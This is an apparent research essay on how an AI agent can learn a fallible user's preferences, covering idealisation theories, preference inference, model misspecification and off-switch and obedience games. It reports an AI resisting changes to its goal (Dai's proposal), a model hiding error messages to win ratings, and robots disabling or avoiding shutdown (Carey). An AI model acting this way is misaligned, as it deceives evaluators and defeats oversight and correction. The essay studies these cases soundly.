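Crazy88 and the co-author reply that these objections matter less for AI. A philosopher who defines a person's good needs a definition that is right in every case, but an AI only needs a reasonably accurate way to find out what is good for its user. It could simulate many versions of the user, starting at different ages and developing in different ways, and let them vote and trade as in a parliament. This would settle their disagreements without any of them having to forget a life. But no member would have lived every life, a random selection might fill the parliament with versions who had gone mad, and the simulated people might themselves deserve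 moral consideration.

The parliament doesn't clearly address the worry about being better off dead. Yudkowsky suggested in his comment that this worry comes from people's habit of judging outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current situation, and counting losses about twice as much as gains. Someone who had known a perfect life would then see an ordinary one as a terrible loss. He thought a good procedure would first replace such judgements with consistent values for whole outcomes. Another commenter thought the ideal self would simply advise improving the actual person's life.

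### Why idealise at all?

David Enoch challenged the whole family of theories in a 2005 paper, "Why Idealize?" Reading a thermometer in good light makes sense because the temperature doesn't depend on the reading, and good light makes an accurate reading more likely. But in a passage reproduced in the forum post *Against Utilitarianism*, Enoch observes that philosophers who base a person's good on her responses usually take those responses to constitute the facts about value, not to track them. If so, it is unclear why what she would want if informed should count for more than what she actually wants. This is a more careful version of the commenter's objection to Dai.

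One reply compares value with colour. Even if being red is nothing more than looking red to people, a tomato that looks grey under a street lamp is still red, because what matters is how it looks in daylight. A fact can therefore depend on people's responses in good conditions rather than on all their responses. But people do not agree on the right conditions for judging a way of life, as they do on daylight for judging colour.

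The glass of bleach suggests another reply. The woman wants water, and knowing what is in the glass helps her get it. The fact matters because of what she wants, so its relevance doesn't depend on an independent truth about value. This justifies correcting people's beliefs about how to get what they want, but it has little bearing on things they want for their own sake.

Sobel defended idealisation, and Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Dale Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders have missed that idealisation can play very different roles in theories that base a person's good on her attitudes. He thinks such theories do have to idealise those attitudes, but not in the way most of them do.

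A designer can avoid Enoch's challenge by treating idealisation as a way to find out what is good for the user, as crazy88 and their co-author do. But then there has to be something to find out, and Dai's machine user may have no true values outside its reliable region. If idealisation instead defines what is good for the user, this problem disappears, but the designer has to justify the choice of ideal conditions.

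### Fred and the two boxes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes basing an AI's goal on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Yudkowsky introduces the idea with one person, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. He says that Fred's decision is to take box A, while his volition is to have box B. Simply handing Fred box A would not really help him. A helper who knew the diamond was in box B could advise him to change his mind, let him look inside, give him box B or quietly move the diamond into box A.

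The savings example works the same way. If the woman had known the fund's manager made up the returns, she would have turned the fund down. She would still want to lend money to her brother, because she already knows he may never repay her.

Fred's volition is easy to work out because he would agree at once if he saw inside the boxes. Yudkowsky calls this a short distance from the actual person. At a medium distance, Fred would agree only after a long education. At a long distance, he wouldn't understand what his volition was. A volition can also be muddled, as when Fred wants a banana only if he hasn't got one, or spread out, when the extrapolation could go several ways. Suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and a helper asks what code he would want an AI to have. He would need years of education to answer, and his answer could depend on how those years went.

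In Yudkowsky's proposal, an AI that finds too much spread or muddle leaves the problem open and calls a programmer, or shuts down. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* page quotes him applying the same rule to a single person. He says the AI should act only on the coherent parts of the extrapolation and keep options open where the extrapolation could go several ways.

This rule supports premise 3 without assuming that unfamiliar outcomes have true values. The sensible judgements of Dai's machine user can be completed in so many ways that the spread outside its reliable region is very high. A helper that acts on the number the machine gives there follows the machine's decision, not its volition. This fails to serve the machine even if the number isn't false, because nothing else in the machine's judgement supports that number over the others.

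Yudkowsky also gives distant volitions more weight as reasons to forbid something than as reasons to require it. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He doesn't think this is a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

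The box example depends only on a fact about a diamond, but another example requires a diagnosis of Fred himself. Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve hurts people. Yudkowsky imagines looking into Fred's mind and finding that he really just hates Steve, but also that he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified that he had ever wanted to kill Steve, so Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition doesn't include the killing.

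Here the extrapolation treats Fred's hatred as a distortion and his principle as his real view. Fred's own wish to be a better person supports this choice, so nobody else has to list his faults. But people can be wrong about their faults too. Suppose a woman is angry because her employer cheats her, but she grew up believing that anger is always wicked. The same method might remove her anger and leave her content to be cheated.

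Yudkowsky is wary of people who claim to know a friend's volition. If Fred has heard a friend's argument and still disagrees, Yudkowsky thinks the friend should accept that, because people are bad at extrapolating each other's volition and enjoy interfering in each other's lives. Yudkowsky doesn't apply this rule to a genie with enormous power. He thinks that giving Fred a genie that explains why his wish is dangerous, then grants it because he insists, would not help him. An agent that manages someone's savings has more information than most friends and far less power than a genie, so it isn't obvious which precautions suit it.

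### Idealised people in a safe environment

Dai idealises a person's surroundings rather than the person. He imagines simulating someone's whole brain in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual environment with other simulated people. The environment doesn't push the person into strange situations too quickly, and no powerful outside agent can manipulate them. An AI's final goal could then refer to the views that a group of such people would settle on after reflection. The idea works the same way if the goal refers to only one person's views.

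Such a simulation would take too much computing power, so Dai suggested telling the AI that it can serve this goal for now by learning from real people. If those people later became corrupted, the AI might by then be powerful enough to stop relying on them and work out directly what the idealised people would want. Dai thought the AI should also resist real people's attempts to change its final goal, since they might be corrupt in a way it can't yet detect. This is a serious problem for a single user, who might change her mind for good reasons and find that she can no longer correct her own agent.

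Shah doubted that idealised people would judge better. He thought he would often trust people in a situation over people reasoning about it from a safe distance. His example was the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who thought waterboarding was an acceptable interrogation technique but quickly changed his mind after agreeing to undergo it. Hitchens must already have known that it was very unpleasant, but he seems to have learned something from the experience that no description had taught him.

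Christiano replied that if an experience improves your views, an idealised version of you can choose to have it. Dai similarly argued that idealised people can try new experiences once they have worked out how to do so safely, while real people have to deal with whatever happens to them. Shah then took back his claim about trusting real people more, although he noted that an idealised person might refuse to be waterboarded even if the experience would help them decide what is best for the real person.

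It is also hard to tell which experiences teach people and which corrupt them. Hitchens changed his mind after being waterboarded, and a person may change hers after taking heroin. Most people would say that Hitchens learned something and that the drug corrupted her, but she may feel just as sure as he did that she now sees clearly. Dai leaves this distinction to the idealised people, who would think about which experiences to have before having any. His definition therefore needs no list of dangerous experiences, but it relies on people recognising dangers they have never met, using judgement that works best in familiar surroundings.

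### Which idealisations need a list of failures

Each of these idealisations asks for a different kind of knowledge from whoever writes the definition:

| Idealisation | What it changes | What the designer has to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | The person knows the relevant facts. | Which facts are relevant |
| Careful thought | The person has time and a suitable state of mind. | Which states of mind help |
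| Freedom from error | The person makes no mistakes in reasoning. | What counts as a mistake |
| Being who one wishes to be | Traits the person rejects become weaker. | How to find the traits the person rejects |
| A safe environment | Nobody manipulates or rushes the person. | Which environments are safe |
| A parliament of selves | Many versions of the person vote. | Which versions get a seat |

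Railton's requirement that a person be free from error most clearly needs an account of failures, which the designer has to supply. Yudkowsky's appeal to the person we wish we were also needs one, but the user supplies it. The other views mainly describe good conditions for thought. They still require some knowledge of human failure, since a designer has to know that manipulation distorts judgement and that accurate information usually doesn't. But this is general knowledge about people, and the designer doesn't need to know which mistakes a particular user makes.

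Dai's demand for an understanding of how humans are unsafe is therefore easier to meet in a definition than it first appears. Acting on the definition is harder, because no agent can put its user through any of these procedures in full. An exam board can provide a quiet room without knowing why any candidate makes mistakes. But if the exam took place next to a building site, the board can't estimate what a candidate would have scored in silence without knowing how much the noise affected that candidate. An agent that sees only what its user says and does in ordinary conditions likewise has to estimate how much those conditions affected the user.

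## Telling a user's mistakes from the user's preferences

If an agent needs a model of its user's mistakes, as the strong conclusion holds, the obvious source is the user's behaviour. The agent can watch what the user buys, eats and says, and try to work out which actions reflect her preferences and which are mistakes. This is difficult because each action results from her preferences and her mistakes together, and the agent sees only the action.

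### Three explanations of the same behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone can't separate a person's mistakes from their preferences. The paper models a person as a reward function paired with a planner. The reward function scores every action in every situation by how much the person wants to take it. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour, and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair explains a person if the planner, given that reward function, produces exactly what the person does.

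Suppose a woman says she wants to lose weight. She never buys cake at the supermarket, but she eats it whenever someone puts a slice in front of her. At least three pairs explain this:

- **Biased.** A slice gives her 3 units of pleasure at once and costs her 4 later, when she gains weight, so eating it is worth −1. But she counts only half of anything in the future. At the table the slice seems worth 3 − 2 = 1, so she eats it. In the shop the pleasure and the weight are both in the future, so the slice seems worth 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 and she leaves it.
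- **Rational.** She always does what she most wants. Eating a slice in front of her is worth 1 and buying one is worth −0.5. She says she wants to lose weight because people approve when she says it.
- **Anti-rational.** She dislikes the taste of cake and wants to gain weight, so a slice costs her 3 at once and brings her 4 later. She also counts only half of the future, and she always takes the option that seems worst. At the table the slice seems worth −3 + 2 = −1, so she eats it. In the shop it seems worth −1.5 + 2 = 0.5, so she leaves it. She says she wants to lose weight because that is the opposite of what she wants.

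| Explanation | What eating a slice is worth to her | What an agent serving her would do |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | −1 | Keep cake off the table |
| Rational | 1 | Serve her cake |
| Anti-rational | 1 | Serve her cake, so that she gains weight |

Watching her for longer wouldn't separate her mistakes from her preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann show that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour. This holds even if the agent already knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

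Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every number in a reward function doesn't change which behavior is best, and observing a perfectly rational person in enough different environments can rule out many wrong reward functions. Neither fact helps when the person's rationality is unknown. If the agent assumes nothing about the planner, then however it acts, it will fall short of the best possible result under some reward function, by at least half the largest shortfall any agent could suffer. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

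### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the right explanation

The anti-rational explanation is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann found that we can't reject it by preferring the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists often do. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function.

Their argument starts from the fact that any explanation of the woman's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so no explanation can be much simpler than a plain description of what she does. But some useless explanations are barely longer than that description, which makes them close to the simplest possible. One is that she wants nothing and just behaves this way. Another is that at every moment she wants to do exactly what she then does. A third is that she always does what she least wants to do, and that whatever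 she does is what she least wants to do at that moment.

The anti-rational reading of the cake is not in this group, but a program can produce it from the biased reading by negating the reward function and reversing the planner. That takes very little code, so the two readings are about equally simple.

An explanation of a person's behaviour that most people would find sensible is probably longer than the useless ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods. A full account of a person would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is irrational. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people changed their minds about which choice in a puzzle was rational after hearing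 an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence for their conjecture that a sensible explanation contains information beyond the behaviour itself.

The result also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a language that can express basic operations, such as reversing a sign, in a short program. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones still doesn't single out the sensible explanation.

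All learning needs some assumptions, though, and machines still learn to recognise cats. The proof doesn't show that good assumptions about people are hard to find. Most people who hear about the woman and the cake will guess that she gives in to temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people usually agree with each other here, and conclude that people must share assumptions about one another that observation alone couldn't have taught them.

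### Choosing what counts as a mistake

They call these normative assumptions. One is that people rarely choose what they want least, which rules out the anti-rational reading. Another is that what someone says calmly about her goals is better evidence of what she wants than what she does when tempted, which favours the biased reading over the rational one. Almost everyone would accept the first assumption, but the second is open to dispute, because a person in a supermarket planning her week may forget how much she enjoys eating with friends.

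An agent could also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want money and think her cards are probably better than his, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and think from his confident manner that his cards are better than hers. Her call fits both explanations, but if we could read her decision procedure, we would see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when those chances are good or poor.

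In the example, the parts of Alice's procedure have names such as "board" and "cards". A brain has no such labels, so an observer would first have to work out what each part of it represents.

In his later work, Stuart Armstrong looks for a person's preferences in the contents of their thoughts. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he accepts that people's actions and statements can both misrepresent what they want. He proposes to look instead at the small mental models in which people compare outcomes and judge one to be better.

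He calls such a judgement a partial preference. Someone going to the cinema, for example, might prefer to invite a friend. The model behind this preference contains the film and the friend's presence or absence, and almost nothing else in the world affects it. The preference is real but narrow, so it doesn't tell an agent what the person would want in every circumstance. (A partial utility function, by contrast, gives numbers to whole outcomes, though only to some of them.)

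Treating these judgements as a person's preferences is itself a normative assumption. Armstrong adds others when he combines the judgements into one utility function:

- Preferences based on false beliefs have to change or go.
- Preferences about the world add together, while preferences about one's own identity combine in a way that doesn't sacrifice too much of any of them.
- A person's preferences about their own preferences, such as wanting to be less greedy, can override these default rules.
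- The result should not end up too far from the preferences the person started with.

The last rule is why he distrusts methods that aim only for a set of values that its holder would approve of. A person's values might change a lot before reaching that point, and the original person might hate the result.

The method finds two partial preferences in the case of the woman and the cake. In the shop she pictures herself a few kilos lighter and thinks that would be better, but at the table she pictures the taste and thinks eating would be better. Both preferences count, so the agent still needs to know how much weight to give each. If she also wishes to be someone who resists cake, that would help the agent decide.

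The method has less evidence to use outside the reliable region. Someone who is closing a computer game usually pictures the screen going dark, and that mental model doesn't include creatures inside the game that may be sentient. Armstrong would sensibly give less weight to judgements about extreme situations, but an agent that has to decide about the game still needs some judgement to weigh. He describes human preferences as changeable, manipulable, contradictory and underdefined. The creatures are a problem because the person's preferences about them are underdefined, and better data about existing preferences won't solve that.

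### Inferring wants, beliefs and biases together

An agent can learn a lot about a user once its designer has narrowed down the possible planners. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that infers what people want while allowing for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter values a reward d steps away at 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience.

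If k is 1 and each step is a day, 110 dollars tomorrow counts as 55, so the person takes 100 dollars today instead. But 110 dollars in 31 days counts as about 3.44, and 100 dollars in 30 days as about 3.23, so the person prefers to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, they change their mind and take the 100 dollars.

Some people foresee such changes of mind. Evans and colleagues simulated two people looking for lunch, who both preferred a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop. Alice, who is naive, took the shortest route to the café, but it led past the doughnut shop and she went in there instead. Beth, who is sophisticated, knew that the doughnuts would tempt her, so she took a longer route that avoided them.

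The program starts with a wide range of possible people, each with a different combination of wants, beliefs, impatience and randomness. It calculates how likely each would be to take the observed route, and gives more probability to those more likely to take it. From Alice's route it infers that she is either very random or naive, and that if she is naive, she values the café slightly more than the doughnuts. Another possible explanation for Beth's route is that she wanted noodles and didn't know the noodle shop on the way was closed.

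In another test, a person ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, while a version without hyperbolic discounting concluded that she preferred doughnuts. Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54 per cent thought she preferred the café. With a margin of error of 7 percentage points, that result is compatible with an even split, so it is weak evidence that the program had the right answer. But it suggests that people don't judge someone's preferences only by counting her choices.

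The program doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because Evans and colleagues gave it normative assumptions. It considers only people who aren't anti-rational. It also assumes that a meal's value before discounting reflects what the person really wants, and that discounting distorts it. A reader who thinks pleasure now matters more to her than pleasure later could accept all the program's predictions and still say she prefers doughnuts.

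An AI agent can also try to learn a person's biases along with their preferences, instead of choosing the biases from a list. Rohin Shah and colleagues worked on a method that learns biases from a person's behaviour in several similar tasks, and concluded in 2019 that this is hard without prior knowledge of the biases.

### Keeping only what the choices agree on

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious method in 2009. It ranks option A above option B only if the person never chooses B when A is available. An analyst can first discard suspect choices, such as those in which the person misunderstood the options. Where the remaining choices conflict, the method leaves the options unranked.

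Suppose a man asks an agent to help him decide when to go to bed. In the morning he ranks eleven o'clock first, one o'clock second and three o'clock last. At night he swaps the first two.

| Choices the agent counts | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| Morning and night | Eleven and one are both better than three, and neither is better than the other |
| Morning only | Eleven, then one, then three |
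| Night only | One, then eleven, then three |

An agent that takes all of a user's choices into account can remind him to be in bed well before three and leave the rest to him. It has only a record of where his choices conflict and no theory of why he changes his mind, so it has much less than a full model of his errors.

An agent learns more about a user's preferences if it discards some of his choices as mistakes, but it needs a reason to discard them. Suppose his choices at night conflict with his choices in the morning. The night choices may be the mistake, because he is tired. Or the morning choices may be, because he forgets then that the late evening is his only time to himself. Treating either set as the mistake is a normative assumption.

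The method doesn't help with mistakes that a person makes every time. The woman with the savings always chose the fund with smoother returns, so her choices don't conflict, and a ranking based on them would put the fraud above every honest fund. An analyst could discard the purchase as suspect, but only after finding out that she had misunderstood what she was buying.

The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to the wider idea of correcting people's choices to reveal what they really prefer. The idea seems to assume that each person has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, and that removing the person's errors will uncover those preferences. They argue that no such agent may exist.

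Suppose a man orders soup when the menu lists soup first and salad when it lists salad first. He knows how both taste and what both cost. If the order of the menu changes what he feels like eating, he has no false belief to correct and may have no hidden ranking to discover. Dai's machine user is a purer case because it has only arbitrary numbers outside its reliable region.

The objection is much weaker when a choice depends on a mistake about facts. The man who wanted antibiotics for his cold would change his request if he knew that they don't treat colds, whether or not his preferences are otherwise consistent. An AI agent can therefore often correct a user's beliefs without assuming that the user has an inner rational agent. It needs something like that assumption when it claims to know which of the user's two conflicting desires is the real one.

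### Learning from users who give in

Online platforms already face this problem with millions of users. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models a platform that wants to make its users better off but sees only how much they use it. The users have inconsistent preferences and often choose in the moment what they don't want overall. Some get very little out of long sessions. The platform can also make a series of changes that each raise usage, until users suddenly quit altogether.

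In the model, content changes that increase usage can make users happier or less happy, and a platform that measures only usage can't tell which kind of change it has made. A video service, for example, might raise viewing time by offering better documentaries or by ending every episode on a cliffhanger.

When an algorithm lacks a good model of its users, the users can try to compensate. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes a user whose reflective part decides whether to start an item the algorithm offers and whose impulsive part determines how long she continues. The algorithm learns from how long she stays. For example, a woman wants calm music while she works but listens longer when the service plays something exciting.

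To steer the algorithm towards calm music, she has to turn down exciting music often enough that offering it becomes less rewarding for the algorithm. Suppose she always accepts calm music and then listens to 4 songs on average, but listens to 10 when she accepts exciting music. Under the paper's condition, she must accept exciting music less than 4/10 of the time, so she has to refuse more than 60 per cent of the offers, including ones she would enjoy. Steering is even harder when other users' tastes shape what the algorithm offers by default.

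A user who keeps refusing exciting music gradually teaches the algorithm about her weakness for it. She wouldn't have to make that effort if the agent already accounted for the fact that her listening time overstates how much she values such music.

### How wrong a user model can be

No model of a user will be perfect, and a wrong one can do more damage than the bias it is meant to correct. *Human irrationality* (2021) tested this in simulations where a robot infers a reward function from a person's behaviour. When the robot knew which bias the person had, the bias sometimes made the inference harder and sometimes easier. When the robot instead assumed a standard model called Boltzmann rationality, the resulting loss was much larger than the differences between biases.

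A Boltzmann-rational person usually picks the best option, and picks other options less often the worse they are. In one simulation, a short-sighted person walks to a reward at the bottom of a grid because they can't see as far as the one at the top. A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one, since otherwise the person would have gone up.

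Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in a user model are harmless. They assume unlimited data and count an error as harmless if the agent still infers a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one. An agent that assumes its user is perfectly rational has no protection against errors in that assumption. An agent that assumes Boltzmann rationality will still succeed if the user tries every action sometimes and takes the best actions most often.

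That covers users who make many random mistakes, but not the woman with the cake, if we interpret her behavior as biased, because her usual action when a slice is in front of her is then the mistake.

If the agent must also correctly rank every other way of behaving, it can safely be wrong only about how random the user is. None of the standard models is robust to an error in the discount rate, which measures how much less the user values a reward the later it comes.

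For example, suppose a user chooses a benefit worth 5 now over a training course that would benefit her in two years. If she halves the value of a reward for every year of delay, her choice shows only that the course is worth less than 20 to her before discounting. An agent that assumes she discounts by only 10 per cent a year will conclude that it is worth less than about 6.2. If its true value is 12, the agent will steer her away from the course, even though she should take it by the agent's own discount rate.

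Skalse and Abate also found that a wrong account of how actions lead to outcomes can mislead an agent in the same way. However, these results require the inferred best behaviour to be exactly right, and Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount rate would usually give a nearly correct answer.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that a small error in an agent's model of a person can lead to a large error in the reward function the agent infers. When actions vary continuously, as in steering a car, then for any set of observed actions and any margin of error, there could be a person whose behaviour stays within that margin of the model but whose true reward function is very far from the inferred one. The proof constructs a person whose behaviour differs from the model only at the actions the agent happened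 to observe. Hong and colleagues think such people are unlikely to exist.

Their positive result requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if increasing the reward for an option makes a person less likely to take some action, increasing it further can't make that action more likely again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Under this condition,

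average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the user model.

The user model's error is the KL divergence between the user's real behaviour and the model's predictions, averaged over the situations the user meets. The constant c is larger when the user's behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. If c is 0.5 and the model's error is 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.04. Halving the model's error halves this limit, so improving the model is worthwhile even if the model never becomes perfect.

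Hong and colleagues tested this on simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control, and on recordings of ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers made their model of the players more accurate, their estimate of the players' goal steadily improved.

This is encouraging, but the goal in Lunar Lander was a single number, the position of the landing pad. A person's values have far more parts, and there is no known right answer to check an estimate against. Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation problem where their condition fails, and they warn that someone who relies on the limit in such a case could get a catastrophically bad result without knowing it.

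Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They argue that Hong and colleagues' assumption that only one reward function fits the data best is usually false, and that nobody knows how often strong log-concavity holds. They also object to measuring error by the distance between the numbers in two reward functions. If a user values tea at 0.01 and the agent thinks she values it at −0.01, the numbers are very close, but the agent will never bring her tea. If she values it at 1 and the agent thinks 100, the numbers are far apart, but the agent will still do exactly what she wants as long as it has scaled up all her other values by the same factor.

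They therefore use a measure that is zero only when two reward functions rank all ways of behaving in the same order. Using it, they conclude that very mild errors in the user model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function.

The two sets of results are compatible. A better model helps when the errors are smooth and the goal is simple, but a nearly correct model can still mislead an agent. This matters for the strong conclusion because an agent that is slightly wrong about a user's discount rate, for instance, may confidently correct choices that were not mistakes.

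### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Some models of a user's errors are much easier to specify, because they only need to describe what the user saw and what she concluded from it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) studies people who rate an AI system's work without seeing everything it did. It proves that training on their ratings can lead a language model to deceive them, or to overjustify its behaviour by putting wasteful effort into looking good.

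Suppose an agent installs software and a woman rates the result from the log on her screen. She gives 0 when the log shows that the installation failed, and 9 when the log is clean, because she takes a clean log to mean a 90 per cent chance of success. If the agent learns to hide error messages, its failures will score 9 instead of 0. It may also learn to print long progress reports that she has no use for, because they make her more confident that the installation worked.

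A designer who models her beliefs can interpret the same ratings differently. Her 9 is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If a success is worth G and a failure is worth 0, then 9 = 0.9 × G + 0.1 × 0, so G is 10. A failure with a clean log is still worth 0, so the agent gains nothing by hiding it.

The belief model doesn't have to be exact in this case. If the designer wrongly thinks that she takes a clean log to mean an 80 per cent chance of success, G comes out as 11.25, and success still ranks above failure. But the designer needs her ratings of more than one kind of log. If she has only rated clean logs, her 9 could mean that success is worth 10 and failure 0, or that both are worth 9.

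In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, modelling what the evaluator can see improved results in proof-of-concept experiments. The paper also proves that the method tolerates some error, but notes major conceptual difficulties. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) takes the same approach to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check.

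This kind of model would have helped the woman with the savings. Her agent would have understood her to be approving a fund with real, steady returns, and would have checked whether this fund had them. With Dai's machine user, the agent would find nothing to correct, because the arbitrary numbers don't come from a false belief.

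## Serving a fallible user by asking, deferring and caution

An agent may not need to know why its user makes mistakes. It could ask before acting, let the user's decision stand, or avoid anything unfamiliar. If these methods were enough, the strong conclusion would be false. They also test premise 4, because each relies on the user's judgement being sound in some cases, and someone has to know which cases those are.

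### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse when a robot should leave a decision to a human. As in Benavoli and colleagues' example of a robot with a new idea, the robot can act at once, do nothing or let the human decide. Here, doing nothing means switching itself off, which is worth 0. If the robot lets the human decide, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off.

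If the human always allows good actions and stops bad ones, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. Acting alone yields 8 − 2 = 6 on average, and deferring to a perfect judge yields 8. If the user gives the wrong verdict with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring yields

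0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 10 = 8 − 10e.

This is more than 6 only if e is below 0.2. In general, when the possible gain and loss are equal, deferring is best only if the user is wrong less often than the robot's own best guess. So a robot that is 99 per cent sure of its guess should defer only to a user who errs less than 1 per cent of the time.

The robot therefore needs one fact about the user's failures, their frequency, which varies by subject. The woman with the savings rarely misjudges bank accounts but often misjudges private funds, so an agent that used her average error rate would trust her too much about private funds.

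The kind of error matters too. If the user wrongly rejects good actions with probability g and wrongly approves bad ones with probability b, deferring yields 8 − 8g − 2b. With a user who approves everything, deferring yields 6, the same as acting alone. It also yields 6 with a user who catches every bad action but rejects a quarter of the good ones. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error. It finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics, so a robot that has them doesn't also need a theory of why the human errs.

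Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because it is clear what the car should do and the toddler is a poor judge of it. For less extreme cases they assume a user who allows an action worth U with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where β measures how erratic the user is. If β is about 7.2, the user misjudges an action worth 10 one time in five, but misjudges an action worth 100 only about once in a million times. In this model, people hardly ever get important decisions wrong. The woman's purchase of the fund was important and she got it wrong, because her mistake about smooth returns had nothing to do with how much was at stake.

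Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot permanently unsure of itself. Beyond a certain point, extra uncertainty makes the robot less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from. The game also assumes that the robot can learn only from the human's verdict. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide for itself.

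Deferring to Dai's machine user fails outside the reliable region. If the user's verdicts there are no better than a coin toss, e is 0.5 and deferring is never better than the better of acting and switching off. The robot then has to rely on its own estimate of the action's value. But if it learned that estimate from the same user's arbitrary answers, the estimate is no more reliable than the verdicts.

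### Obedient and disobedient robots

In the off-switch game, the robot makes one decision. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders, learns the human's preferences from them, and can disobey. If the human is not perfectly rational, the best possible robot does better on average than one that always obeys, and it eventually obeys only the right orders. The more erratic the human, the larger this advantage eventually becomes, but the longer the robot takes to learn.

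A simpler robot in the paper assumes its user has whatever preferences make her orders so far most likely. It doesn't need an accurate estimate of how erratic she is, because an error only scales all the preferences it infers by the same factor, which doesn't change what it does. The best possible robot does need one, because it has to decide how much weight to give her orders against its earlier beliefs.

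This counts against the more demanding forms of the strong conclusion, but only for random errors. The robot still assumes that its user gives better orders more often than worse ones. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people's errors aren't this simple.

The robot also has to know what the user cares about. Suppose it thinks that only the length of a walk matters, and the user picks the second-longest of three walks because it has a view of the sea. On that belief, she would have picked the longest walk if she liked long walks and the shortest if she disliked them, so the robot concludes that she made a mistake and takes her on a different walk.

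In simulations, robots that lacked such features were less obedient than they should have been, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient and still eventually made the best decisions. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

They also suggest a test in which the robot obeys its first ten orders, say, and checks whether its own method would have led it to obey each one if that had been the only order it had received. If the robot would often have disobeyed under that method, it is probably missing something and should go on obeying. This fallback is sensible only if the user's literal orders are tolerable, unlike an order to buy the smoothest fund.

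### When the agent's own model is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that a robot defers for the right reasons only if its designers have programmed it correctly. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) In one of his examples, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. In one case out of ten, a programming error reverses a sign, and the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 or 54. It then takes the risky action whatever the human tells it.

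In 5 per cent of cases, the robot is faulty and the risky action is harmful. These cases lower the average result by 2.5, which is more than the other cases can offset. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it. If the designers build in a command that always shuts the robot down, the human can achieve an average result of 0.9. But the problem returns if the robot can avoid the place where the human can give the command.

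Rewarding the robot for shutting down has drawbacks too. If the reward is large, a robot that works properly also shuts down and achieves nothing. If the reward equals what the robot expects to gain by continuing, it may still avoid the switch for a trivial advantage. Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even when the rest of the system contains serious errors. The robot should also have a slight incentive to keep the module.

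This is a good reason not to rely only on the agent's uncertainty. But the switch protects the user from the agent's mistakes, not from her own. The woman with the savings liked the fund, so she would have had no reason to press it.

### Trusting a goal only where someone tested it

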